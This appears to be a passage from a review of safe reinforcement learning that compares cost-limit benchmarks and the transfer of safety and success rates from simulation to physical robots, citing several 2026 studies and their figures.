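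A cost limit that is easy to meet in one task can leave an agent with little reward in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost limit of 20 to several tasks. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a return of 23.5 in the goal task, but only 1.8 when it had to push a box and 2.6 when it had to press buttons. The other methods did not do meaningfully better, so the two harder tasks could not be used to rank the methods. The paper therefore favors a separate limit for each task. This makes comparisons between methods more informative, but hides how much reward agents would lose under a fixed safety requirement in the harder tasks.

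### From simulated hazards to physical robots

In a simulator, a programmer decides what counts as danger and how much each kind matters. In Detonator's Dilemma, killing a neutral creature counts as 1 unit of danger and each health point the agent loses counts as 0.04, so one creature matters as much as 25 health points. A different ratio might make another policy the safest. The simulator records every unsafe event the programmer defined and no others, whereas a real robot's sensors can miss a collision and its designer can overlook a hazard.

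Simulated tests are still useful for comparing algorithms under identical conditions and exposing weak ones. An algorithm that exceeds its limit when the simulator reports every cost correctly is unlikely to do better with unreliable sensors. But the failure rates and losses of return in these tests are not estimates of what would happen on a physical machine. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that Doom lacks detailed physics and that behaviour learned there would need significant adaptation for real use.

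Evidence from physical robots is scarcer because real attempts take time, equipment and often human supervision, and a failure can damage objects (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a policy with a CVaR constraint on a wheeled Jackal robot. Over 500 real trials, the success rate was 90.0%, compared with 98.3% in simulation, while the safety rate stayed at about 99%. Safety carried over better than performance in this case, but the laboratory was set up to match the simulated layout. These rates are for a single policy, so they do not show how much the constraint lowered the success rate.

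Simulation was more misleading for a walking robot. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) counted how often the robot's joints exceeded their torque and speed limits. The learned policy alone averaged 3.14 violations per second in simulation and 10.04 on the real robot. A filter that corrects the policy's commands removed all violations in simulation, but the better of its two versions still left 0.80 per second on the real robot. In a separate simulated test, the filter kept the robot up about 20% longer, so these limits did not conflict with performance. The experimenters ran that test only in simulation, partly to avoid damaging the hardware.

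Success rates in simulation can overestimate or underestimate real-world success. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) found that several methods did well in simulation but failed to transfer reliably to a physical robot. The paper's own policies often had higher success rates in reality, because the simulator varied the conditions so widely that the simulated task was harder.

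To measure how return varies with the budget on a physical robot, researchers would have to run the dangerous policies as well as the safe ones. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 5% failure rate takes about 430 trials of each policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The more dangerous policy would fail about 43 times in those trials.
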